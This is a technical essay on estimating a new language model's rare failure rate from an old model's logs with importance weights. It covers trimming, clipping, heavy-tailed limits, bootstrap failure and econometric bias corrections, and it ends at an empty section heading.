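# Trimmed importance weights and rare AI failures: can old logs give honest confidence intervals for a new model?

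## Estimating a new model's failure rate from an old model's logs

Off-policy evaluation is the estimation of how one decision-making system would perform from data that another system produced. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is any rule that assigns probabilities to actions. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt and draws one. A developer who has run one model for a year may want to know how often its replacement will produce harmful outputs, which may be so rare that a modest test of the new model would find none. Estimating that rate from the old model's logs is an off-policy problem. The logs contain prompts, the old model's outputs and, for at least some outputs, a label of harmful or harmless.

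Let π0 be the old model and π1 the new one, so that π0(y | x) is the probability that the old model answers prompt x with output y. Let H equal 1 if an output is harmful and 0 otherwise. The failure rate p is the probability that H = 1 when the new model answers a prompt from a stated distribution. The distribution must be stated because a measured harm rate depends on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule and the sampling protocol as well as on the model (Kaur, 2026, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*). For now, suppose that the logged prompts come from this distribution and that the labels are correct.

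### Why anyone would reweight logs

The obvious way to estimate p is to run the new model and count its failures. Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, call the problem "particularly easy" when the feedback concerns the evaluated model's own responses, because the observed frequency is then an unbiased estimate. Using old logs instead therefore needs a justification.

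Reusing old logs saves money because somebody has already paid for the labels, and a busy service accumulates far more outputs than any test suite contains. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) add in *OTROPE* that online evaluation can be risky, and that human annotations tend to come from earlier models than the one being evaluated. Reweighting the logs doesn't expose users to the new model.

These reasons are weaker than they look. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) notes that off-policy evaluation normally assumes that nobody can run the new policy, whereas with language models generating text is cheap and only expert grading is expensive. The method below also requires the probability that the new model gives to each logged output. Anyone who can compute that probability can run the new model, and could instead have it answer the old prompts in private. Reweighting can therefore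 save only the cost of labeling, which is small if an automatic judge supplies good labels cheaply. The case for using old logs is stronger for agents, where running the new model means letting it act on real systems. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) accordingly defines the task as estimating an agent's performance without running it in the real environment.

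### The importance weight

The importance weight of a logged output is

w = π1(y | x) / π0(y | x),

the factor by which the new model is likelier than the old one to write it. Suppose, for illustration, that a prompt has only four possible outputs, two of them harmful.

| Output | H | π0 | π1 | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a refusal | 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.5 |
| B, a safe answer | 0 | 0.490 | 0.735 | 1.5 |
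| C, a mildly harmful answer | 1 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 1 |
| D, a detailed harmful answer | 1 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 6 |

The old model fails 1% of the time and the new one 1.5%. E0 denotes an average over the old model's outputs, and E1 an average over the new model's. Computing E0[w] multiplies each weight by π0, which cancels the denominator and leaves the sum of the π1 column, so E0[w] = 1. Similarly, E0[wH] is the sum of π1 over the harmful outputs, which is the new model's failure rate p. In the table this is 0.009 × 1 + 0.001 × 6 = 0.015. The average of wH over n logged outputs is therefore an unbiased estimate of p.

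That conclusion holds only if the old model gives some probability to every harmful output that the new model might write, a condition called overlap. If the old model could never write D, the average would settle at 0.009 however many logs the developer collected. A tiny but positive probability is nearly as bad in practice. A sample of 1,000 logged outputs from the table has a 37% chance of containing no D. If D is missing and C appears nine times, which is about the usual number, the standard 95% interval runs from 0.3% to just under 1.5% and misses the true rate.

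The identity E0[w] = 1 offers a check, since it holds for any two models, however different, if there is overlap and the recorded probabilities are right. *Advantage Matching* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, plots the average weight of whole responses during training and treats a departure from 1 as a sign of mismatch between the model being trained and the one that produced the samples. But a response's weight is a product of likelihood ratios, one for each token, and QuantEcon's economics lecture *Mean of a Likelihood Ratio Process* describes how such products behave. Their mean is exactly 1 at every length, but their distribution grows so skewed that an ordinary simulation fails to recover it. A sample average far below 1 may therefore mean only that the sample contains none of the few enormous weights.

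Small differences per token can make these sequence-level weights large. If each of 500 tokens is 1% more likely under the new model, the whole response has a weight of about 145. The KL divergence, the usual measure of distance between the models, is the average of log w over the new model's outputs, and it is 0.14 in the table.

### What the variance depends on

The variance of the estimate is (E0[w²H] − p²)/n. H is its own square, which is why it appears only once. One of the two factors of w cancels against π0 as before, and the other remains:

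E0[w²H] = E1[wH] = p · E1[w | H = 1].

The last factor is the average weight of the new model's own failures. In the table it is (0.009 × 1 + 0.006 × 6) / 0.015 = 3. Fresh sampling has variance p(1 − p)/n, which is nearly p/n for small p, so n logged outputs give about the same precision as n / E1[w | H = 1] fresh runs. Here 10,000 logged outputs would give about the same precision as 3,300 fresh runs.

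The weights of harmless outputs do not affect this factor, however extreme they are. The factor is below 1 when the old model is more likely than the new one to write the harmful outputs, and logs are then better than fresh samples. In the lectures *Monte Carlo*, Owen (2018) warns that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance. Infinite variance is the relevant possibility for a developer whose new model has acquired a new way of failing, because the old model hardly ever wrote the new model's characteristic failures.

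The standard diagnostic, the effective sample size, does not detect this. It equals (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) and is roughly the number of equally weighted observations that the sample is worth. For ten thousand logs from the table it is about 7,900, more than twice the true figure, because the abundant harmless outputs have moderate weights. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) derives the formula through a series of approximations that eliminate the function being averaged (here H). In the paper's extreme case, the two distributions are identical, so every weight is 1 and the effective sample size equals n, but the relative error for an event still grows without limit as the event becomes rarer. The formula also never falls below 1, so it cannot detect an infinite variance.

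### Trimming, clipping and self-normalising

Practitioners usually trim or clip large weights. Trimming drops every observation whose weight exceeds a threshold c. With c = 5, trimming removes D from the table and lowers the expected estimate from 0.015 to 0.009. This drop of 0.006 is the trimming bias. Clipping keeps the observation but caps its weight at c, which gives an expected estimate of 0.009 + 0.001 × 5 = 0.014. In both cases the estimate is too low, so the new model looks safer than it is.

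Clipping can distort the estimated failure rate even when it affects few observations. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) clips its weights at 50 and reports that this affects at most 0.29% of them. Those weights are for a choice among tools and styles, so they are much less extreme than weights for whole texts, and the outcomes are not rare harms. In the table, D makes up only 0.1% of the old model's outputs but 40% of the new model's failures.

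Self-normalising divides the weighted sum of failures by the sum of the weights instead of by n. Take five logs with weights 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 6, the last of them harmful. The plain average is 6/5 = 1.2, which is impossible for a probability, while the self-normalised estimate is 6/10 = 0.6. The effective sample size is 100/41, or about 2.4. Self-normalising always gives a result between 0 and 1, but it adds a bias that shrinks as n grows. For rare events, it can do more harm than good. *Structured Neural SDEs for Functional Calibration* (2026), which estimates rare-event probabilities for simulated random paths, reports the plain average as its main figure. The self-normalised version was markedly worse there because paths that miss the event can carry large weights, which disturb only the denominator. The paper also tries capping the weights at the square root of n, which is 100 for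 ten thousand paths.

### The same weights in economics

Economists arrived at these weights through a different problem, such as estimating what people would earn on average if everyone took a training programme, when only some did. Let D be 1 for people who took part and 0 for everyone else, let Y be earnings, and let e(X) be the probability that a person with characteristics X takes part. Inverse probability weighting (IPW) averages DY/e(X) over the whole sample, so a participant who had a one in fifty chance of taking part counts fifty times.

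This is a case of off-policy evaluation. The old policy treats a person with probability e(X), and the new policy treats everybody. A participant's weight is therefore 1/e(X), and a non-participant's is 0 because the new policy leaves nobody untreated. Hence w = D/e(X), and e(X) = 1/w wherever the weight is not zero. The economists' "small denominators" correspond to large weights in machine learning, so discarding people for whom e(X) is below b means trimming the weights at c = 1/b.

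Ma and Wang (2019), in *Robust Inference Using Inverse Probability Weighting*, measure how heavy the tail of the weights is with an exponent γ, the tail index. The chance of a weight above t falls roughly as t to the power −γ. If the chance is exactly that, one weight in a million exceeds 100 when γ = 3, and one in a thousand does when γ = 1.5. When γ is below 2, the variance is infinite, and the estimate may not follow a bell curve even in large samples. In their setting, γ is exactly 2 if e(X) is uniform between 0 and 1, because the chance that the weight D/e(X) exceeds t is then 1/(2t²). They also find that the trimming bias is of the same order as the share of the population with e(X) below the threshold. For a language model, the counterpart of that share is the probability that the new model writes a harmful output with a weight above c, which was 0.006 in the table.

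The translation is exact, but economists must usually estimate e(X), whereas a developer who holds both models can compute w. However, w is a product of several hundred factors, unlike any weight economists use.

### Coverage, and what makes an interval honest

The coverage of a method for building intervals is the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true value. A 95% interval should have coverage of at least 95%, but the textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, meets only a weaker version of this requirement. Its coverage approaches 95% as the sample size n grows with the true value held fixed. How large n must be depends on the true value, which is unknown. Suppose the failure rate p is 1 in 100,000 and the developer takes 10,000 fresh samples. About 90% of the time, the samples will contain no failures. The estimate and its standard error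 will then both be zero, so the interval will contain only 0 and miss p. Coverage is therefore below 10%. Ten million samples would be enough to fix this for the same p, but coverage would still be below 10% if p were 1 in 100 million.

Statisticians call a confidence interval honest if its coverage guarantee holds uniformly over a stated class of cases. The term goes back to Li (1989), *Honest Confidence Regions for Nonparametric Regression*. Robins and van der Vaart (2006), in *Adaptive Nonparametric Confidence Sets*, require the worst coverage over the class to reach the stated level in the limit as the sample size n grows. The textbook interval fails this test because at every n there is some failure rate p for which its coverage is too low. But meeting the requirement in the limit doesn't guarantee coverage at the actual sample size. Armstrong and Kolesár (2017), in *Finite-Sample Optimal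 Estimation and Inference on Average Treatment Effects Under Unconfoundedness*, therefore require the worst coverage over the class to reach 95% at the actual n. They can meet this requirement exactly when the errors are normal with known variance; without that assumption, they use the limiting version. From here on, "honest" means that an interval has at least the stated coverage in every case in the class at the actual n.

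The choice of class in that definition strongly affects how long the interval must be. *Estimating Treatment Effects Under Bounded Heterogeneity* (2025) proves that where there is no overlap, any interval valid over an unrestricted class has unbounded expected length in the worst case. A failure rate cannot exceed 1, so its interval cannot be infinitely long. But if the old model never writes certain outputs and the developer assumes nothing about them, the upper end must allow for all of them being harmful.

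### The yardstick: zero failures in n fresh runs

Fresh sampling gives an upper bound that is honest in the strict sense and requires no knowledge of importance weights. If the failure rate is p, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound after n clean runs is the p at which this chance equals 5%, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications, as a good approximation for n above 30. Kaur applies the same reasoning to AI safety tests. Ruling out a harm rate of 1% takes 299 clean prompts, and AdvBench, a public test set of 520, has enough prompts for this. But 520 clean results hardly distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1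 in 2,000, because they shift the odds between the two by a factor of only 0.77.

To bound the failure rate at 1 in 100,000, the rule requires 300,000 runs without a failure. If one of them fails, the requirement rises to about 474,000. A developer is unlikely to see no failures unless the model is much safer than the bound. At a true rate of 1 in 200,000, all 300,000 runs are free of failures only 22% of the time. Estimating the rate takes more runs than bounding it. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) puts the requirement at around a million samples for a 1-in-100,000 event, which would yield ten failures on average. Producing a separate figure for each of many prompts multiplies the number of samples needed, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes naive repeated sampling as computationally infeasible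 at scale.

The benchmark for reweighted logs is therefore 300,000 labelled fresh outputs. If the new model's failures have an average weight of 100, the variance formula above implies that matching the precision of those fresh runs takes 30 million labelled logs.

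## Limit theory: what heavy-tailed weights and trimming do to an estimate

The textbook confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem. If n independent observations come from a distribution with finite variance σ², the error of their average is approximately normal with standard deviation σ/√n, and the approximation improves as n grows. The theorem holds because each observation contributes only a negligible part of that error.

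Heavy-tailed weights break this condition. If the weights have tail index γ, about n·t^(−γ) of n weights exceed t. The largest weight is roughly n^(1/γ), the value of t at which this count falls to one. With a million observations and γ = 3, the largest weight is about 100 and alone moves the average by 0.0001, a tenth of the 1/√n = 0.001 that sets the scale of ordinary sampling error. With γ = 1.5, the largest weight is about 10,000 and moves the average by 0.01, ten times that scale. One observation can then account for much of the error, so there is no reason to expect the error to follow a bell curve.

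Standard software doesn't warn of this, because every actual sample has a finite variance and therefore a standard error. For language models, the importance weights also have a finite variance in principle if the old model gives every token some probability and responses have a maximum length. The number of possible outputs is then finite, so the weights have a maximum. But if that maximum is far larger than any weight that n logs are likely to contain, the sample behaves much as if the variance were infinite.

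### Identified, but at a slower rate

Econometricians call a quantity identified if unlimited data would determine it. In *Irregular Identification, Support Conditions, and Inverse Weight Estimation*, Khan and Tamer (2010) found that when a quantity is identified only because some weights are arbitrarily large, no estimate of it can converge at the regular rate of 1/√n. One of their two examples is the average outcome under a treatment, where information about people who almost never take part comes only from the few who do.

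The result applies to any well-behaved estimator, not only to weighting, because it concerns the semiparametric efficiency bound, the smallest variance (after multiplying by n) that such an estimator can reach in large samples. The bound depends on the average of 1/e(X) over the population, where e(X) is the probability of taking part. *Three Routes to One Answer* (2026) is therefore right that probabilities approaching 0 do not by themselves make the bound infinite. If P[e(X) ≤ x] = x², the average is 2, even though some people have probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. If e(X) is uniform between 0 and 1, the average is infinite. *Heavy Tail Robust Estimation and Inference for Average Treatment Effects* (Chaudhuri and Hill, 2024) is too broad when it summarises Khan and Tamer as showing that the bound is infinite once e(X) may come arbitrarily close to 0.

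Uniform probabilities arise easily, as in an example of Khan and Tamer's that Chaudhuri and Hill discuss. A person takes part if a characteristic X exceeds a random disturbance U. When X and U have the same logistic distribution, e(X) is uniform, and the error of the best trimmed estimate shrinks like √(ln n / n), slightly slower than the usual 1/√n. Chaudhuri and Hill then multiply X by a coefficient β and find that the variance is infinite for every β of 1 or more. In the logistic case, P[e(X) ≤ x] falls like x^(1/β), which gives γ = 1 + 1/β, or 1.5 when β = 2. So the tail grows heavier as the recorded characteristics predict participation better.

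### How common small probabilities are

Ma and Wang assume that this tail has regular variation, which means that for small x, P[e(X) ≤ x] behaves like x^(γ−1), with γ > 1. Formally, P[e(X) ≤ tx] / P[e(X) ≤ t] tends to x^(γ−1) as t falls to 0, which also allows slowly changing factors such as logarithms. Halving a small threshold therefore cuts the share of people below it by about the same proportion each time. About a quarter of them remain if γ = 3, and about 71% if γ = 1.5.

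The weights have a steeper tail than the probabilities because a person with a tiny e(X) rarely shows up as a participant. Among people with e(X) below 1/t, the average of e(X) is about (γ−1)/γ times 1/t. Hence

P[D/e(X) > t] ≈ ((γ−1)/γ) · (1/t) · P[e(X) < 1/t],

which falls like t^(−γ). For a developer, the two exponents belong to the two models. Outputs with a weight above t make up a share of about t^(−γ) of what the old model writes and t^(−(γ−1)) of what the new model writes. If P[e(X) ≤ x] = √x, so that γ = 1.5, weights above 10,000 belong to one old output in three million but to one new output in a hundred.

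Ma and Wang's other assumption concerns the outcome Y. Its tail must be thinner than that of the weights, which is always true for a label of 0 or 1. The distribution of Y among people with e(X) near 0 must also approach a fixed distribution as e(X) shrinks. This gives what they call tail balance, which means that the proportions of positive and negative values among the extremes of DY/e(X) become stable. Those proportions affect the shape of the limit when single observations can dominate a sum. A failure rate has no negative values, so the requirement is that the harmful share of outputs approaches a fixed number above zero as the weights grow. If the share tended to zero, the weighted failures would have a lighter tail than the weights.

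Regular variation can fail. Ma and Wang mention a population with a region where almost everybody is untreated, which puts a spike in the distribution of e(X) at or very near 0. A developer would face the same problem with a new kind of output that the old model almost never produced.

### The limit without trimming

The dividing line is γ = 2 because the mean square of the weights is finite only above it. A person with probability e contributes 1/e² with probability e and 0 otherwise, so the mean square is the average of 1/e(X). If P[e(X) ≤ x] is exactly x^(γ−1), this average equals (γ−1)/(γ−2), which is 2 at γ = 3, 11 at γ = 2.1 and infinite at γ = 2. Above 2, the ordinary central limit theorem applies even though e(X) can be arbitrarily close to 0.

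When the tail index is exactly 2, the variance is infinite but the limit is still normal. The mean square of the weights up to t grows only like log t, which is too slow for single observations to dominate the sum. Cavaliere, Georgiev and Taylor (2011) give the example of the Student t distribution with two degrees of freedom, whose sums must be scaled by √(n log n) instead of √n. The same logarithm appears in Khan and Tamer's logistic example.

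When γ is below 2, Ma and Wang prove that the error shrinks like n^(−(1−1/γ)), up to slowly changing factors. This rate is the size of the largest weight, n^(1/γ), divided by n. Cutting the error to a tenth normally takes 100 times as much data, but it takes 1,000 times as much at γ = 1.5 and a million times as much at γ = 1.2.

When γ is below 2, the limit is a Lévy stable distribution, one of the possible limits for sums of heavy-tailed variables. It has a smooth density, usually without a closed formula, and becomes the normal distribution as γ rises to 2. It is symmetric only if the positive and negative tails are equally heavy. A failure rate has only a positive tail, so its limit is as skewed as a stable distribution can be. The chance that this limit falls below its mean is 1/γ, so two samples in three underestimate the failure rate at γ = 1.5, and about 91% do at γ = 1.1. The estimate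 remains unbiased only because the occasional sample with a huge weight overestimates the rate by a lot.

Estimating e(X) first does not change the limit when γ < 2, because the error in the estimated probabilities vanishes faster than the error of the weighted average.

Estimating γ from data is harder. Avella Medina, Davis and Samorodnitsky (2025), in *Estimating Quantile Treatments Without Strict Overlap*, did so with the National Supported Work data, from an American job-training programme of the 1970s. For the comparison group's weights, an automatic procedure gave γ ≈ 4.3, well inside the range where the standard normal limits apply. But from plots based on the 100 most extreme observations, they judged 1.73 a reasonable value and concluded that those limits do not apply.

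### Three amounts of trimming

Trimming at e(X) = b removes weights above c = 1/b. Its effect depends on how c compares with the largest weights in an untrimmed sample of size n, which are of order n^(1/γ). For γ below 2, Ma and Wang distinguish three regimes as n grows and b shrinks.

| Trimming | Cut-off c relative to n^(1/γ) | Limit of the noise | Trimming bias relative to the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
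| None or light | far above | skewed Lévy stable | negligible |
| Moderate | of the same order | neither stable nor normal | of the same order |
| Heavy | far below | normal | dominant |

No trimming threshold gives the estimate both a normal limit and negligible bias. Trimming heavily enough to make the limit normal also centers it on the wrong value. Lighter trimming avoids this bias but leaves the noise skewed.

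The limit under moderate trimming is generally complicated because it depends on the whole distribution of outcomes at small probabilities. The formula is much simpler when labels are 0 or 1. Each retained failure then contributes at most c, and the shape of the limit depends only on γ, which is still unknown, and on the ratio of the cut-off to the noise scale.

A cut-off c that stays fixed as n grows also gives a normal limit, but the estimate then converges to a different quantity, the rate of failures whose weights are below c. Ma and Wang consider fixed trimming hard to justify unless the researcher is willing to reinterpret the result.

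### Bias, variance and the threshold that balances them

The bias formula follows from what one person contributes. Someone with probability e takes part with probability e and then counts 1/e times. The two factors cancel, which leaves μ1(e), the average outcome among participants with that probability. Dropping everyone with e(X) ≤ b loses the average of μ1(e) over those people. When b is small, μ1(e) is close to its limit μ1(0) for all of them, so

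bias ≈ −μ1(0) · P[e(X) ≤ b].

For the variance, square the contribution. The square is Y²/e² and occurs with probability e, so its expectation is μ2(e)/e, where μ2(e) is the average squared outcome. Write A(b) for the average of 1/e(X) over the population, counting people below the threshold as zero. Then

variance ≈ μ2(0) · A(b) / n.

Ma and Wang can use the single value μ2(0) because the smallest remaining probabilities dominate A(b) when γ is below 2.

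Now raise b slightly, so that trimming also removes a thin layer of people who make up a share δ of the population. The squared bias grows by 2μ1(0)² · P[e(X) ≤ b] · δ, and the variance falls by μ2(0)δ/(nb). The mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance, reaches its minimum where these changes are equal:

b · P[e(X) ≤ b] = μ2(0) / (2n · μ1(0)²).

In practice, Ma and Wang replace P[e(X) ≤ b] with the share of the sample that has e(X) ≤ b, and the two averages with estimates. They prove that choosing the threshold from the data in this way does not change the limit. An economist can count the people below b because the characteristics of non-participants are also recorded. For a developer, the equivalent is the share of the new model's outputs with a weight above c. Estimating it directly requires fresh outputs from the new model, but no labels.

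This threshold suits a point estimate much better than an interval. For small b, A(b) is about (γ−1)/(2−γ) times P[e(X) ≤ b]/b, a relation that Avella Medina and colleagues derive from a standard theorem on power-like tails. Inserting it shows that at the optimal threshold

bias² / variance ≈ (2−γ) / (2(γ−1)).

The bias, measured in standard errors, does not depend on the sample size. It is 0.35 at γ = 1.8, 0.71 at γ = 1.5 and 1.41 at γ = 1.2. If the noise were normal, a nominal 95% interval around the uncorrected estimate would cover the true value about 94%, 89% and 71% of the time, respectively. For a failure rate, the true rate would be above the interval in nearly all the misses.

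Chaudhuri and Hill point out that the bias from trimming vanishes when the weighted outcome has a symmetric distribution, because the losses on the two sides cancel. Weighted failures are never negative, so their losses cannot cancel. Chaudhuri and Hill also prefer to trim by the size of the weighted outcome DY/e(X) rather than by weight, since the weighted outcome is the variable whose variance may be infinite. With labels of 0 and 1 and the same cut-off, the two methods give the same estimate, because harmless outputs contribute zero whether or not they are trimmed.

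### A common outcome with a million observations

Suppose a million people are eligible for a programme, P[e(X) ≤ x] = √x, and the outcome is 1 for half the people at every value of e(X) and 0 for the rest. Then γ = 1.5. Since a 0/1 outcome equals its own square, μ1(0) and μ2(0) are both 0.5, and the right-hand side of the threshold rule is 0.5 / (2 × 1,000,000 × 0.25) = 0.000001. The product b√b equals this value at b = 0.0001, so the cut-off for the weights is 1/b = 10,000.

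The bias is −0.5 × √0.0001 = −0.005, or 1% of the true value. A(b) is about 100, so the variance is 0.5 × 100 / 1,000,000 = 0.00005, which gives a standard error of 0.0071, or 1.4%. The mean squared error is 0.000075. Observing the outcomes of about 3,300 randomly chosen people would give the same accuracy, although a third of the million people take part and supply an outcome.

The bias comes from the 10,000 people with e(X) below 0.0001, who make up 1% of the population. Their average probability of taking part is a third of that threshold, so the expected number who take part is one third. In about 72% of samples none of them does, so trimming removes nothing and the trimmed and untrimmed estimates are identical. Both are 1% too low on average in those samples, because the samples contain no information about 1% of the population. The untrimmed estimate offsets this shortfall in the remaining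 samples, where a single positive outcome with a weight above 10,000 adds more than 0.01.

Other cut-offs in the same population show the light and heavy regimes.

| Cut-off for weights | Expected estimate | Relative bias | Relative standard error | Bias in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.450 | −10% | 0.4% | 24 |
| 10,000 | 0.495 | −1% | 1.4% | 0.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4995 | −0.1% | 4.5% | 0.02 |

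With a cut-off of 100, the estimate's noise is close to normal, and the typical interval runs from 0.446 to 0.454. The interval almost never contains 0.5. With a cut-off of 1,000,000, the bias is negligible, but about two thirds of the variance comes from weights above 100,000, and only one sample in a hundred contains such a weight. The standard error computed from an ordinary sample is therefore much smaller than 4.5%, and the interval is too short.

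More data would shrink the bias and the standard error in the same proportion. With a billion people, the optimal cut-off rises to a million, the bias falls to 0.1% and the standard error falls to 0.14%.

Subtracting the bias requires knowing μ1(0), the average outcome among people for whom the expected number of observations in the sample is one third, so any value for it comes from extrapolation. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) makes the extrapolation explicit by computing worst-case bounds on the trimming bias from a stated assumption about how smoothly the outcome varies. It then calculates how irregular the outcome would have to be to overturn the main finding.

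### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

A researcher who distrusts the normal formula usually turns to the bootstrap. It draws n observations with replacement from the sample, recomputes the estimate, repeats this thousands of times and builds an interval from the spread of the results. The bootstrap uses the sample in place of the population, which works poorly when the population's rarest members matter most.

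Athreya (1987), in *Bootstrap of the Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, showed that for heavy-tailed data with infinite variance, the bootstrap distribution of the mean remains random in the limit, so two very large samples from the same population can give quite different intervals. Knight (1989), in *On the Bootstrap of the Sample Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, gave a different proof, and Hall (1990), in *Asymptotic Properties of the Bootstrap for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, showed that a few extreme sample values determine the outcome. *Necessary Conditions for the Bootstrap of the Mean* (1989) proves that even a weak form of bootstrap consistency requires data whose averages tend to a normal limit, which rules out the untrimmed estimate whenever γ is below 2.

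In the million-person example, 72% of samples contain no weight above 10,000. Their resamples can't contain one either, so the bootstrap assigns such weights zero probability. If a sample has one positive outcome of weight 50,000, its resamples contain that observation zero times, once or twice with probabilities of about 37%, 37% and 18%, and the bootstrap estimates jump in steps of 0.05. But a new sample from the population would have a 97% chance of containing no weight that large.

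Avella Medina and colleagues give the calculation behind this. The expected number of extreme values in a resample of size m varies between original samples of size n, with variance proportional to m/n. When m = n, this variance doesn't shrink as n grows. Much smaller resamples avoid the problem, which is why Ma and Wang use subsampling. Trimming heavily enough to make the noise normal would also fix the bootstrap's estimate of the spread, but the interval would still be centred on the trimmed estimate and wouldn't account for its bias.

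### Clipping, self-normalising and other estimators

Heiler and Kazak (2021), in *Valid inference for treatment effect parameters under irregular identification*, obtained stable limits without trimming for both plain weighting and doubly robust estimators. A doubly robust estimator predicts each person's outcome from their characteristics and applies the weights only to the prediction errors. Good predictions make those errors smaller, but unless the predictions are perfect, an error can still carry a weight of 10,000, so the heavy tail remains.

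The weighting estimator that Heiler and Kazak study is self-normalised, meaning that it divides by the sum of the kept weights. This changes the trimming bias to approximately −(μ1(0) − θ) · P[e(X) ≤ b], where θ is the true average. The bias now depends on how much the dropped people differ from everybody else. In the million-person example they do not differ, so self-normalising removes the bias completely. It does not remove the bias in the four-output table from the first section, because every dropped output is harmful. Dropping output D there gives 0.009/0.994, or about 0.0091, when the true rate is 0.015. A developer worried about new kinds of failure should expect a bias closer to the one in the table.

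Avella Medina and colleagues clip the weights instead of trimming them as Ma and Wang do, dividing by the larger of e(X) and b. For a plain average, this reduces the bias at a given threshold to 1/γ of the trimming bias, because the extreme observations still contribute to the estimate. In the million-person example with a cut-off of 10,000, clipping lowers the bias from 1% to 0.67% but raises the variance by a third. At the best cut-off for clipping, about 4,800, the mean squared error is roughly 8% below the lowest that trimming can achieve. In their simulations, clipping helps most when the tails are very heavy.

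Their main subject is quantiles, such as the income that 90% of people would stay below if everyone took part in a programme. An outlying income has little influence on a quantile, but a large weight distorts it as much as it distorts an average, and the error again shrinks like n^(−(1−1/γ)). They also let the quantile level τ approach 0 as the sample grows. In the growth of the noise, nτ then replaces n, so a million observations count as a thousand when τ is 1 in 1,000. The theorem requires that nτ grow without limit and that extreme outcomes among people with very small e(X) be as common as in the whole population, to within a fixed factor.

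## Econometric corrections for trimming and how they performed

To correct the trimming bias, econometricians need μ1(0), the average outcome among people who almost never take part. They estimate it by extrapolating from people somewhat above the threshold, so their confidence interval has to allow for both the extrapolation and the heavy tail.

### Fitting a curve near the edge

Ma and Wang estimate the missing part with a local polynomial regression, an ordinary regression on powers of one variable, fitted only to observations in a chosen window. The procedure has four steps.

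1. Trim at the threshold b and compute the weighted average.
2. Take the participants with e(X) below a second, larger value h, and regress their outcomes on e(X) with a straight line or a quadratic.
3. Use the fitted curve to predict an outcome for every person with e(X) ≤ b, whether or not that person took part. Add up the predictions and divide by n.
4. Add the result to the trimmed average.

The window h solves n · h^(2p+3) · P[e(X) ≤ h] = 1, where p is 1 for a line and 2 for a quadratic. With this h, the error caused by fitting too simple a curve is about as large as the error caused by having too few outcomes.

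In the earlier example of a million people with γ = 1.5 and an average outcome of 0.5, the straight line is fitted over a window that reaches h = 0.081. About 285,000 people are in this window, and the 7,700 of them who take part give an estimate of the line's height at zero with a standard error of 0.014. With the weights cut off at 10,000, only 1% of people are below the threshold, so the correction adds back the missing 0.005 with an error of about 0.00014. This is negligible beside the estimate's own standard error of 0.0071.

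The correction also allows much heavier trimming. With a cut-off of 100, trimming lowers the estimate by 0.05 and the correction adds this back. The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.003, compared with a root mean squared error of 0.0087 for the best uncorrected estimate. This is a favourable case, since the average outcome is the same at every probability and a straight line fits it exactly. But Ma and Wang prove that the correction leaves the limit distribution unchanged for a wide range of thresholds, provided the thresholds shrink quickly enough as n grows. A fixed threshold does not meet this condition, because the error in the fitted curve would remain too large relative to the sampling error.

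### An interval from subsamples

Removing the bias does not make the noise normal. Ma and Wang therefore estimate its distribution by subsampling:

1. Draw m observations from the sample without replacement, with m much smaller than n.
2. Repeat the trimming and the bias correction on this subsample.
3. Subtract the full-sample estimate from the subsample estimate and divide by the subsample's standard error.
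4. Repeat many times and find the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of these ratios, q1 and q2.
5. With θ̂ for the full-sample estimate and s for its standard error, report the interval from θ̂ − q2·s to θ̂ − q1·s.

Dividing by the standard error is called self-normalising the statistic (this is different from dividing by the sum of the weights). The researcher then doesn't need to know how fast the error shrinks, because a huge weight inflates both the numerator and the denominator. The interval can also be lopsided. When outcomes are positive, a subsample with no huge weights tends to have both a low estimate and a small standard error. This makes the ratio strongly negative, which raises the upper end of the interval.

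The theorem requires m to grow without limit while m/n tends to 0. Ma and Wang use m = n/log n in their simulations, which for a million observations is about 72,000, or 7% of the sample. The variation between samples that makes the ordinary bootstrap fail is proportional to m/n, so subsampling at this size reduces it only by a factor of 14.

Ma and Wang warn that the correction can be unreliable if the distribution of e(X) has a spike at or very near zero, because the fitted curve must extrapolate to people unlike those who supplied the outcomes.

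### The job-training data

Ma and Wang tried the method on a standard test case from the National Supported Work programme. The data combine 185 participants with a comparison group of 1,157 people from a national household survey. The programme also ran a randomised experiment, so the reweighted estimate of its effect on 1978 earnings can be compared with the experimental estimate of $1,794.

The target is the effect on participants, which equals their average earnings minus a weighted average of the comparison group's earnings, where each comparison person has weight e(X)/(1 − e(X)). Very large weights now come from probabilities near 1. A comparison person with e(X) = 0.96 has a weight of 24, and since the weighted sum is divided by 185, 13% of this one person's earnings is added to the comparison average. Ma and Wang judge from a histogram of the estimated probabilities that γ is well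 below 2.

Without trimming, the estimate was $1,451 and the subsampling interval ran from −$1,763 to $2,739. The interval extends $3,214 below the estimate but only $1,288 above it. The longer lower side is expected because a sample without the rare, heavily weighted earners makes the comparison average too low and the programme's effect too high. Trimming at the threshold that minimises the mean squared error removed the five comparison people with probabilities above 0.96. Ma and Wang fitted the correction to comparison people with probabilities above 0.71, and the interval became more symmetric.

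As the trimming threshold varied, the corrected estimates stayed close to the experimental benchmark and their intervals changed little, whereas conventional intervals were narrower and moved with the threshold. Conventional intervals ignore the trimming bias, so each is an interval for the quantity defined by its threshold.

This is good evidence of stability but weak evidence of coverage, because coverage is how often intervals contain the true value across many samples, and this is only one sample. An interval $4,500 wide would also contain the benchmark even if the estimate were off by $1,000 in either direction.

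### Using the smoothness of the joint distribution

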